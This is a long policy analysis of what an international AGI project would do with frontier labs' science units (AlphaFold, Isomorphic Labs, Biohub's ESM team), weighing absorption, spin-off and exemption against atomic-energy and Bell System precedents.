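# What would happen to the science divisions of frontier AI labs under an international AI project

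## The proposed international project and the science units it would reach

An international AI project would be a body that several governments set up to develop the most capable general AI, with a legal or practical monopoly on doing so. It would take over work now done by frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A general-purpose model, such as Gemini or Claude, learns from broad data and performs many unrelated tasks. Frontier labs have also produced science units, which are teams and companies, inside a lab or spun out of one, that build or use AI for scientific research. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and its parent company, Alphabet, owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design business that came out of DeepMind. A protein team at Meta left to form the start-up EvolutionaryScale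 and now works at Biohub, a non-profit research organisation. Plans for an international project are about general-purpose models and contain little about the science units.

Governments are a long way from any such project. Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The American dialogue with China covers testing practices and a channel for incident alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Britain hopes for a safety pact at the G20 summit it will host in November 2027, but few people know what form the pact would take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's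 reporting in December 2026.

### Why anyone wants a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest plan, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but it usually means a system that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work.) They argue that auditing a finished model is too late if the model can pick up dangerous abilities during training, and that governments don't wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before they control it. Overseers therefore have to watch the training itself and be able to stop it. The three then move straight to one facility for the whole world and a ban on everyone else. This is a bigger step than they make it look, since inspectors with the power to stop a run could work in five companies as well as in one. The argument for a single facility also depends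 on competition, because safer designs take longer to build and perform worse, so the unsafe ones win a race.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that has published a series on the subject, also gives the race as the main reason for an international project. A developer with no close rival could slow down at the dangerous moments, and Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems are speeding up AI research. Such a developer could also favour less dangerous uses of AI and more easily protect its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run the model. The note lists more bureaucracy, less innovation and the danger that whoever controls the project abuses it as drawbacks. Its author calls it work in progress and holds the conclusion tentatively.

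In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he finished in September 2024, Belfield (2025) also argues that if the largest training runs come to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, very few companies will be able to afford them whatever governments do, and a joint project would reduce the number of frontier efforts from perhaps four to perhaps one. All this assumes that more computing power will keep producing more capable models. Belfield concedes that his scenarios would be much less motivating if that stopped, or if better algorithms let small developers catch up.

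### Moving the lab or hiring it

A government that wanted the project would still have to decide whether to move the existing labs' people and assets into a new institution or leave the labs as companies and pay them to do the work.

MAGIC is close to a pure case of transfer. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a single secure site, cut off from the internet, where the world's leading experts would work in separate compartments, subject to background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Staff could be imprisoned for breaking their non-disclosure agreements, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar AI projects after they left. *Taking control* (2023) also describes the plan, with closed-off facilities, an isolated network and a consortium that hires researchers from around the world.

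Both texts speak of recruiting people. That the project would also take over a lab's computers, patents and model weights is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to start by experimenting with the largest current models, and private companies own those. A lab that may no longer train large models would also be left with thousands of specialists and a great deal of hardware that it couldn't put to their old use. The plan does have a looser variant, a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, which its authors think would be harder to secure. (One of them, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, has lately been pressing for the prohibition itself.)

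Forethought's note gives the most detailed version of the contract route. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. The note leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Members would invest capital, receive a return and agree to ban frontier training runs outside the project.

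Governments vote in proportion to their equity. The United States holds 52%, the other founders share 15%, and countries that keep the rules share 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages, and companies can buy some of it but get no votes. The United States can therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. These include which lab gets the development contract, when to release a model's weights, and whether to pass intellectual property to a private company. The United States and all the other founders together hold 67%, so an American government could not pick the contractor by itself and would need the support of nearly all its allies.

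The project would then contract development out to one or more companies; Forethought's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, partly to make the contract attractive to them. It would own the intellectual property from the work, including the resulting models. The draft treaty lets companies worth more than a trillion dollars join as shareholders, so Alphabet could in principle be both a contractor and a non-voting part-owner.

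The precedent is Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), member states signed interim agreements in 1964, a private American company called COMSAT managed the system, and outside companies built the hardware under competitive contracts. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by 1969, without having to move any aerospace company's engineers into an international body. Members also had free access to all inventions and technical data, a term that would worry a drug company. Forethought acknowledges one weakness in the comparison, which is that governments had a much larger role in developing satellites than they have had in AI, so they now know less about what they are buying.

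Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies that would lead to a similar arrangement without forbidding companies to train frontier models. The newest chips would go to the partnership first, and at some point perhaps only to the partnership, until the remaining projects merged into it. He thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely because governments would have to either pay market price for the companies, which runs into trillions of dollars, or seize them, which the companies would fight in court and in politics. Companies that stayed outside the partnership could still train models below frontier scale or build on the partnership's models, and licensed organisations in member countries might receive and adapt its model weights.

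If governments choose transfer, someone will have to decide on the day the project starts whether a frontier lab's protein-modelling team moves too, because the staff around it will be leaving. If the team moves, its scientists will work behind an isolated network, and under MAGIC's rules reviewers will vet their research before they share it, even with colleagues in member countries. If it stays, it will be in a company that has lost its main research effort and probably much of its computing staff.

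If governments have chosen a contract, the science team can keep working as before, because its employer still exists and has taken on a very large customer. Planners have to decide what happens to the science units only under a transfer, since a contract lets them leave the units where they are without addressing the question.

Hiring labs as contractors could still affect their science units. Forethought's draft gives the project the intellectual property in its own work, which appears to exclude whatever a contractor's other teams invent. It is less clear who would own a drug candidate that a science team finds with the help of a model the project paid for. Belfield's chip queue would affect science units sooner. Even if no rule mentioned science, a unit that needs the newest hardware would have to wait behind the partnership, perhaps for a whole generation of chips.

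### Absorb, spin off, exempt

There are three options for a science unit, and they differ in who owns it afterwards. Absorbing a unit means moving its staff, models and intellectual property into the international project. Spinning it off means moving it to an owner independent of both the lab's parent company and the project. Exempting it means leaving it with its present owner and letting it keep training its own models.

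The permission matters because a monopoly needs a rule against training elsewhere, and most designs limit the computing power used to train a model, regardless of the model's purpose. A spun-off unit might also need permission, because a change of ownership wouldn't reduce the computing power its training runs require.

MAGIC shows how little the existing plans settle about the fate of science teams. Hausenloy and colleagues promise that narrow AI models will "flourish" under their ban, which seems to exempt models like AlphaFold. Yet they also expect the consortium's own first outputs to be scientific breakthroughs, and their example is an extension of what AlphaFold can do. The consortium would need people who know how to build such a model, which suggests it would absorb existing teams. The two passages are compatible, since a project could do protein science while others did it too, but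 they leave unclear whether a particular team would stay where it is or join the consortium.

### The units

AlphaFold is the best-known product of these units. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. The order of the amino acids is easy to read, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the positions of the atoms from that order and scores its confidence in each part of the prediction. AlphaFold 2, the version that became famous in 2020, starts by collecting the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one is often harmful without a matching change at the other. The network combines this evidence with what it has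 learned from shapes that laboratories have already solved to predict the structure. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Drug designers care most about the small molecules, because many medicines work by binding to a pocket in a protein.

AlphaFold is a specialised scientific model that learns from one kind of scientific data and does a limited set of tasks. Isomorphic's successor to AlphaFold, the Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), is also a specialised model. The company claims that IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest pairings of protein and small molecule, but The Pharma Letter notes that nobody has independently replicated the figures.

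| Science unit | Owner | Legal form | Location | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's science teams | Alphabet, through Google | Teams inside the lab, with no company of their own | Mainly London | AlphaFold |
| Isomorphic Labs | Alphabet, with outside investors | Separate company, an Alphabet subsidiary | London, with a research office in Lausanne | IsoDDE and the drug candidates designed with it |
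| The former Meta protein team (EvolutionaryScale) | Biohub | Team inside a non-profit | San Francisco Bay Area | The ESM family of protein models |
| OpenAI's science group | OpenAI | Staff inside the lab | San Francisco | Mainly OpenAI's general-purpose models, put to work on research |
| Anthropic's science group | Anthropic | Staff inside the lab | San Francisco | Mainly Claude, put to work on research |

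The three choices fit some rows better than others. Isomorphic already has its own shares, staff and contracts, so a buyer could take it over. DeepMind's science teams would first have to be separated from a larger organisation. The former Meta team has already left its frontier lab, so the project would reach it only through a rule on training. For the groups at OpenAI and Anthropic, it is hard to say what a spin-off would consist of, because their main tool is the model that the project exists to control.

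No known design for an international project names any of these units. Forethought comes closest by listing Google DeepMind among possible contractors, and MAGIC by mentioning AlphaFold. Any more specific claim about what would happen to the units is an inference from the general plans.

Demis Hassabis connects two of the rows. He co-founded DeepMind, founded Isomorphic, and shared a Nobel prize in 2024 for AlphaFold. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He also became chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the lab and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The man who built up the science therefore no longer manages the lab day to day, and his successor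 has told staff that his primary focus is the plan for Gemini, the general-purpose model. If an international project absorbed DeepMind but not Isomorphic, and adopted rules on outside work like MAGIC's, Hassabis would have to choose between the two.

The same announcement included a borderline case of a spin-off. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, and told *The New York Times* that being outside a public company gives him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries with AI. Axios calls the company independent, but Google is an investor and will supply its cloud computing. Whether Discovery Loop is independent of Google depends on how large Google's stake is and how easily the company could rent computers from another provider.

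## The case for absorbing the science units

The main reason to absorb the science units is that they could give member governments something useful early on, before the international project had anything else to offer. Members would have to stop their own companies from training the largest models, monitor their data centres, control chip exports and help pay for a laboratory that might need many years to produce a general system it trusted. Most of them have no frontier lab and would be giving up the chance of ever having one.

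### Early results to share

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that their consortium, MAGIC, begin with narrow systems that each tackle a specific scientific task. They mention a cure for cancer and longer life as possible results. Staff would check that each output was safe before releasing it. MAGIC would move on to general-purpose models only after it had automated research in some narrow fields and judged its systems safe enough. Those models could earn enormous sums, and the members would have to agree on how to divide the money. Scientific information is easier to share, because giving it to one more country costs almost nothing.

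On this timetable, science might be the consortium's only product for years. If it started without a protein team, it would have to build one while its members waited, even though several good ones already exist. Absorbing DeepMind's science teams and Isomorphic would give it working models on the first day, the people who built them, and a list of drug candidates.

A predicted protein structure or a research paper is easy to copy, but a medicine still needs clinical trials and a factory. If the project publishes the results that are easy to copy, countries that stayed out get them free and have no extra reason to join. If it keeps them for members, it withholds medical knowledge from patients elsewhere, which would look like a step backwards when anyone can already download AlphaFold's predicted structures. Hausenloy and colleagues count the shared science as an incentive to join but don't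 address this problem. Early results would probably do more to keep governments in the project than to bring them in, because a minister can show voters a new antibiotic more easily than an averted catastrophe.

### Security, staff and disguised work

Absorption would also put sensitive work inside one security perimeter. A science unit has its own model weights and training code, and some of its staff know how the parent lab trains its largest models. If the unit stayed outside the perimeter but used the project's general-purpose model, it would need a connection into a network that the planners want to isolate.

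Hausenloy and colleagues think secrecy on this scale is possible, citing the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and they write that the military kept its nature secret from 1942 to 1946. That overstates the secrecy, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built it. Fences and isolated networks do little to stop someone with authorised access, and absorbing a science unit would give that access to a few hundred more people. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that researchers needn't move to a single site because they can work remotely. The security argument is therefore good for units that work with the general-purpose model every day or whose own models would be dangerous if leaked, but weak for the rest.

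Building the two kinds of model takes many of the same people. Biohub's ESM protein models, for example, learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. The training program hides some amino acids in a sequence, and the model learns to fill them in. An engineer who can keep thousands of chips working together on that task can do the same for a chatbot. The project would want these people for its own research and would also prefer that nobody else hire them to build a forbidden model.

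But a science unit also employs biologists and chemists whose skills would add little to general AI. *Taking control*, the later paper on the MAGIC plan, attributes the danger to scaling, which means building ever larger and more autonomous systems, and says that most applied research, such as cancer detection, is not concerned with scaling. If that is right, the talent argument covers only a unit's machine-learning engineers. If the project took only the engineers, the biologists would have nobody to train their models, so the project would have to take the whole unit or damage it.

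The remaining argument is that a company that had to give up general AI could cheat by continuing the work in a large science division. It might start with a model trained on chemistry papers, then add computer code because chemists write code, then mathematics, then general reasoning problems to make the model a better assistant. Each addition would have a scientific justification, and after a few years the model might do most of what Gemini does. Inspectors would have to judge what the model was for, with the company disputing every point. If the project absorbed the division, the company would have no scientific reason to run large training jobs, and inspectors would only need to check whether it was running any. American planners made the same argument about uranium in 1946.

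### Safe and dangerous work in the 1946 plan

Their plan appeared in the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. David Lilienthal, the head of a government power agency, led the consultants, who advised a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material.

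*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued for ownership over inspection. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would struggle to catch a lawful mine that was diverting some of its ore. But the existence of any mine outside the Authority's control would be a warning, whatever its owner's motives, if only the Authority were allowed to mine uranium.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* applied this rule only to activities it called dangerous, meaning those that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after subtle alterations. The problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. The report therefore reserved uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives for the Authority.

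Countries, companies and universities could do the safe work, some of it under licence. The clearest case was radioactive tracers in science and medicine, which the consultants saw no safety reason to limit. They also accepted small research reactors and, with less confidence, power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which was altered so that it would not readily explode. They estimated that anyone who diverted fuel from such a station would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

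They thought a complete monopoly would be "hard to live under", and that the security plan might lose support because of the resentment this caused. In their view, both the Authority and others should be free to do safe work.

Read literally, the plan would treat AlphaFold like the tracers, so the plan is a precedent for leaving science units alone. A supporter of absorbing them could answer with the consultants' own test, under which an activity was safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, whatever its operators intended. A small reactor with denatured fuel passes this test because it cannot make a dangerous amount of bomb material. A building full of AI chips can train a protein model one month and a general-purpose model the next, so it fails. The comparison with tracers therefore fits a finished protein model much better than it fits the computers that trained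 it.

Absorption isn't the only way to control a facility that can be used for both science and frontier AI development. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed licensing research reactors. An international Atomic Development Authority would approve each reactor's design, lease the fuel and send its scientists to visit as both colleagues and inspectors. An AI project could control the science units' chips in much the same way.

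The consultants also wanted the Authority to do research. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as knowledge grew, and thought that only the best-informed body could tell where it lay. If another material turned out to be usable in weapons, they wanted the Authority to be the first to know. Similarly, an AI project with no biologists would have to rely on outsiders to tell it whether a new protein model was dangerous. This is a good reason for the project to have a biology team, but a weaker reason to take over an existing one, especially as the consultants wanted the Authority to encourage private and national research and to grow no larger than necessary.

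### What the Atomic Energy Commission kept and what it shared

Nobody ever set up the Authority. Talks at the United Nations reached a stalemate in the autumn of 1947, when the Soviet Union would not accept the American terms (Creager 2009, *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*). The nearest real test is therefore a national one. At midnight on 31 December 1946, the US Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency chaired by Lilienthal, took over most of the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories. It was supposed to protect a monopoly on a dangerous technology and also spread the benefits, as an international AI project would be.

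The Atomic Energy Commission kept biology and medicine within its own organisation. Its *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) describes a new Division of Biology and Medicine to direct the work. Scientists at its Clinton laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, studied the effects of radiation on heredity, and those at Argonne, near Chicago, studied the poisonous products of nuclear fission. The cancer programme provided beds for selected patients at several Commission laboratories and helped pay for research at outside hospitals and universities.

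The Commission took over buildings and equipment but left most of the staff employed by contractors. The University of Chicago ran Argonne under contract, the chemical company Monsanto ran Clinton, and a non-profit formed by nine universities ran Brookhaven, a new laboratory on Long Island. Contractors employed about 55,000 people at the Commission's sites, while the Commission employed roughly 5,300. A government could similarly own a frontier lab's science unit while a university, or even the old parent company, employed the staff.

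The best evidence for absorbing the science units comes from radioisotopes, unstable forms of elements that give off detectable radiation. A doctor can give a patient a little radioactive iodine and measure how much the thyroid takes up, or use a larger dose to destroy diseased tissue. Before the war, physicists made radioisotopes expensively and in tiny amounts in cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles. The bomb programme's reactors could make them in bulk.

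The Manhattan Project began shipping radioisotopes in August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited a working distribution system, including one subcommittee for allocation and another for uses in people, according to ACHRE's *The AEC Assumes Responsibility for Radioisotope Distribution*, part of an official American inquiry into radiation experiments on people. The Commission counted 246 shipments in the second half of 1946, 699 in the first half of 1947 and 953 in the second half. Nearly 300 institutions received isotopes in 1947. By then the supply had outgrown the number of people trained to use them, and an average laboratory could afford most types.

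Over five years, more than 18,900 radioactive shipments went to American users, including more than 600 universities, laboratories and hospitals, and 1,100 went abroad, according to Physics Today's *Isotopes* (1952). The total had reached nearly 64,000 by 1955, according to the publisher's description of Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013). The Commission doesn't deserve all the credit for the nuclear medicine that followed. *‘Building the atomic clinic’* (Mattes, Philippe and Rentetzi, 2026) traces the field's growth through exchanges that also involved Sweden, Taiwan, India and Belgium. Still, a body whose main business was weapons supplied civilian science on a scale nobody had managed before.

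Foreigners fared much worse, and for the Commission's first months they could not buy its isotopes at all, although Creager notes that none of the isotopes it was considering for export could directly help anyone build a bomb. By mid-1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign requests, 73 of them for medical research or treatment. The new arrangements also cut off an older supply from Ernest Lawrence, who ran a cyclotron laboratory in California. He had sent isotopes to European colleagues in the 1930s but couldn't resume after the war because the Army and then the Commission were funding his laboratory.

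The commissioners voted four to one in August 1947 to allow isotope exports. Lewis Strauss, who voted against, doubted that any safeguard would stop other countries from using the isotopes to military advantage. The State Department had to approve each country, and recipients had to report every six months, use the isotopes only for their stated purpose, and let visiting scientists inspect the work. Those visits also helped American intelligence. By the end of 1948 the Commission had sent 356 shipments abroad, about 90% of them for medical treatment or physiological research, with Sweden and England the largest customers.

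An international AI project would be dealing with its own members rather than with foreigners, as the Commission was, so it should have less reason to refuse them. But it might not trust them all equally. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join the ban while far fewer took part in the most advanced research. A member with none of its own scientists inside the project could be treated more like a Swedish hospital in 1947 than an American one.

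The project would also have less control over the model weights it shared than the Commission had over isotopes. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a hospital that wanted more had to ask again, and the Commission could refuse. A member with a copy of the weights could keep using them indefinitely without asking again. The project could keep some control by letting members send questions to a model without giving them the weights, but they would then depend on the project as the hospitals depended on Oak Ridge.

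### Objections and replies

The embargo supports the complaint that secrecy would slow publication, and isotope exports remained controversial after they began. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper attacked the Commission at congressional hearings for sending a tiny quantity of radioactive iron to Norway, an American ally, where a defence laboratory wanted it for research on steel. Creager recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos during the war, suggested that isotopes were no more use to a weapons programme than a shovel. Critics were suspicious of isotopes largely because the isotopes came from the agency that made the bombs. Even a harmless protein model would probably meet the same suspicion if it came from the same guarded site as the world's most capable AI.

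A defender of absorption can point out that the Commission required its American isotope users to publish their results. The AI project could require the same of its science unit, which would work outside the inner fence and publish unless a reviewer objected within, say, thirty days. This would make it easier for the unit to publish, but it would remove most of the security argument for absorption, because the unit would work in ordinary offices with a normal internet connection.

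Scientists might also refuse to come. A treaty can transfer computers and patents, but staff can resign, and MAGIC's monitoring and non-compete clauses would give them reasons to. Much of the technical talent at Los Alamos left weapons work in 1946, though the Atomic Energy Commission reported that some of it became available again in 1947. By then the FBI had completed more than 40,000 background investigations for the programme. After the Commission gave a fellowship to a scientist with a record of Communist Party membership, Congress demanded FBI clearance for every fellowship applicant, in biomedicine as well as physics.

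The usual reply is that a monopoly attracts people. Hausenloy and colleagues expect researchers to come for computing power they couldn't get elsewhere, and a physicist who wanted a large reactor in 1947 did have to deal with the Commission. This should work for people who want to build general AI, but it is much less likely to work for protein scientists if universities, drug companies and Biohub can still train models like theirs. Contracts like the one with the University of Chicago would help, since the staff would keep their employer and colleagues. But if the contractor is Alphabet, the science units would still be run by the company that might have used them to disguise its general AI work.

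Absorbing Isomorphic would make a safety body the owner of a drug business, responsible for outside investors' interests and partners' confidential data. Isomorphic's drug candidates might become more valuable if the project trained its next model sooner, and the project is supposed to remove that kind of pressure. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency.

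The project could keep the models and leave drug development to others. The 1946 consultants suggested a similar division for isotopes. The Authority could produce them in its large reactors, but states and private organisations should handle separation and purification, a complicated industrial process that posed no threat to security. An AI project could likewise publish promising molecules or license them to companies for testing. That would remove most of the commercial pressure, but it would also break up Isomorphic, because the people who design the molecules would work for the project and those who test them would work elsewhere.

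Finally, absorption would concentrate power over medicine. In 1947 five commissioners decided whether a hospital in Copenhagen could have American isotopes, and competition weakened their control more than any appeal did. Canada had started up a large new reactor at Chalk River shortly before the commissioners voted that August, and the majority argued that the United States should lead on exports rather than reluctantly follow Canada or Britain. Britain's foreign shipments overtook Oak Ridge's within a year of starting, and in 1951 the Commission began to allow sales to foreign industry, as Canada and Britain already did. If an AI project had a worldwide monopoly on scientific models as well as general ones, a country it refused would have no other supplier.

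The best reply is to absorb particular units without reserving their field for the project, as the consultants recommended for safe atomic work. Universities and companies could go on building protein models, and patients would not depend on a single board. But Alphabet could then hire a new protein team the next day, which would reopen the loophole that absorption was meant to close. To prevent that, the project would have to bar former frontier labs from training scientific models while allowing everyone else to. That would stop Alphabet, but a drug company with enough chips could still disguise general AI work as science, and inspectors would again have to judge what a model was for.

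## The case for spinning the science units off

A spin-off addresses the disguise problem by changing who owns the science. Alphabet would have strong reasons to continue its general AI work under another name, because it would still have the engineers and the know-how, and its shareholders would have just lost a great deal of money. A drug company, a charity or a new firm that bought its protein team would have much weaker reasons to do so, because it would want drugs or papers from the team and would not have lost a general model like Gemini.

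A separate company also has its own accounts, payroll and computing bills, so an inspector could compare its spending on chips with the models it reported training. That is harder inside Alphabet, where data centres also run search and video. The new company would still need permission for large training runs, but inspectors would be examining a small business with one purpose.

The international project would not have to run laboratories, own drug candidates or look after Isomorphic's outside investors. Private buyers would pay the parent company for the science units, so taxpayers would have less to compensate it for. The scientists would keep ordinary jobs in ordinary offices and be free to publish and resign.

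All this depends on finding a funder willing to support the unit for many years, and on the new owner being as independent as it looks. One protein team has already left a frontier lab, and its history is relevant to both conditions.

### From Meta to Biohub

In August 2023 Meta disbanded a team of about a dozen scientists who had trained a language model on proteins. Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, describes the decision as part of Mark Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency", when the company laid off more than 20,000 people. Alexander Rives, who led the team, started EvolutionaryScale with a core group of colleagues. He told Goldman that he wasn't terribly surprised, since Meta is not a biotechnology company, and that the team had wanted to train larger models anyway.

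EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024 that it had raised more than $142 million. Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and the venture firm Lux Capital led the round. Amazon also invested, as did Nvidia's investment arm. Rives said the sum reflected the computing power that such models need. On the same day, the company announced ESM3, a model that works with a protein's sequence, shape and function together. A researcher can specify any combination of the three, and the model proposes a protein to match. The company used it to design a new fluorescent protein, of the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. Academics could use open versions for free, and drug companies would pay for a commercial one.

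EvolutionaryScale remained independent for a little over two years. In November 2025 its team joined Biohub, the non-profit that Zuckerberg founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan, and Rives became Biohub's head of science. The company's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, called this a "strategic transaction" with the couple's philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and gave no price (*Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*, 2025). Rosetta Commons, an academic consortium that works on protein design, says that Biohub recruited the team (*Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*).

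In May 2026 Biohub released ESMC, a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and ESMFold2, which uses ESMC to predict three-dimensional protein structures (Biohub, 2026). It also released the ESM Atlas, which contains 6.8 billion sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the small binders worked, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the binders derived from antibodies.

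Biohub says that ESMFold2 is better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. Outside scientists quoted in Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* were impressed but more cautious. Sergey Ovchinnikov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that Biohub hadn't compared ESMFold2 directly with some strong open-source rivals, and that Isomorphic had made similar gains with a proprietary model. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wondered how well ESMFold2 would handle proteins very unlike the known ones, because the first ESMFold had struggled with them. Even so, the team was still near the front of its field almost three years after Meta let it go.

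The funding is encouraging for anyone who favours spin-offs. A dozen scientists who had lost their jobs raised $142 million within a year, without backing from a parent company or a government. But venture capital supported them for only about two years, and a charity stepped in before it was clear whether sales to drug companies would cover the cost of the next model.

EvolutionaryScale's history is less reassuring about independence. Two of its backers, Amazon and Gross, were also involved in developing general-purpose AI. Amazon trains its own models and has invested heavily in Anthropic, and Gross had just helped found Safe Superintelligence, a start-up created solely to build superhuman AI. Goldman doesn't report that either controlled EvolutionaryScale, but a rule barring general AI developers from investing would have excluded both. The team then moved to Biohub, where Mark Zuckerberg,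 whose company had dismissed the scientists, was helping to pay them again. Biohub is legally separate from Meta, so a rule based only on corporate ownership would have allowed the move. To keep the people who run frontier labs away from the science, the rule would also have to cover individuals and their charities.

The team's policy on openness changed with each owner. Meta published the early ESM models, EvolutionaryScale charged drug companies, and Biohub put no restrictions on commercial use. Rives led the science throughout, so the differences probably came from how each owner made its money. Planners who want open models should therefore ask whether a unit's buyer needs revenue from them. Biohub's open release also benefited from investors' money, since Scientific American reports that ESMFold2 builds on a language model the team unveiled in 2024, when it was still a company.

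Meta laid people off and some of them started a business, but nobody planned this as a separation. Meta had already published the earlier models and no longer wanted the work, so nobody had to agree a price for the unit, divide its patents or promise it computing power. A government that ordered Alphabet to sell Isomorphic would be dealing with an owner that wanted to keep it. The case is also famous because it turned out well, and nobody writes the history of laid-off teams that scatter to different employers.

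### What the Bell System cases measured

Economists have studied how forced separation affects research most closely in the case of the Bell System, the old American telephone monopoly. AT&T was the holding company. Its operating companies ran the telephone networks and bought their equipment from Western Electric, another subsidiary. Bell Laboratories, which invented the transistor and the solar cell, did the research. The US government acted against the system twice, first opening up Bell's patents while leaving the company whole, and later breaking it up.

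The first case began in 1949, when the government sued to split Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied to keep the company together. The two sides settled in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

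Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on the Bell patents by counting citations, since a patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technical field and number of citations up to 1949. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. Other companies then began to cite the Bell patents more, a difference of 17% over five years. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, while large, older companies increased theirs by about 6%.

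None of the gain came in telecommunications. Anyone could now build a telephone with Bell's technology, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), also reports a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

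Watzinger and colleagues found that the limit on Bell's business also shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only field where it could still sell anything. A sale agreement could similarly bar a spun-off science unit from selling general-purpose AI. The unit would then have little commercial reason to develop it, but the ban would not cover a model it trained for its own use.

The second case did change the structure of the industry. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local operating companies, which became seven regional firms that could buy equipment from any supplier. Western Electric's share of the system's equipment supply fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% by 1986.

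Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared 232 technical categories in which Bell had been active with several thousand neighbouring categories in which it had not. Patenting in the two sets had moved together through the 1970s. Between 1982 and 1990, patents by American inventors rose 19% in Bell's categories relative to the others (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies outside the Bell System produced the whole increase. About half of it came from firms already working in the same technology, which had apparently lacked a customer before the breakup.

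Bell's own successors did less well, at least in the number of patents they filed. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared them with an artificial company built from IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's patenting before the break-up. The successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison company, a drop of 24%. But they filed about 16 more patents a year in the top tenth for citations than a similar comparison predicted. On the day of the break-up, *The New York Times* had warned that Bell Labs might give up long-term research for quick product development. The citations don't support that warning, at least up to 1990.

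Neither case was a laboratory spin-off. In 1956 only the right to use some patents changed hands. In 1984 AT&T kept most of Bell Labs, and the regional companies shared a smaller research company, Bellcore. AT&T parted with most of Bell Labs only in 1996, when it spun off its equipment business as Lucent, well after Watzinger and Schnitzer's data end. Patents are also a rough measure of research, and would be a poor one for a team like Biohub's, which gives its models away.

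Bell's rivals gained from the 1984 breakup because Bell had controlled a network that all of them needed. Isomorphic doesn't control anything like that, and a start-up that designs proteins can download ESMFold2 instead. If governments forced Alphabet to sell Isomorphic today, the rest of the field would probably gain little.

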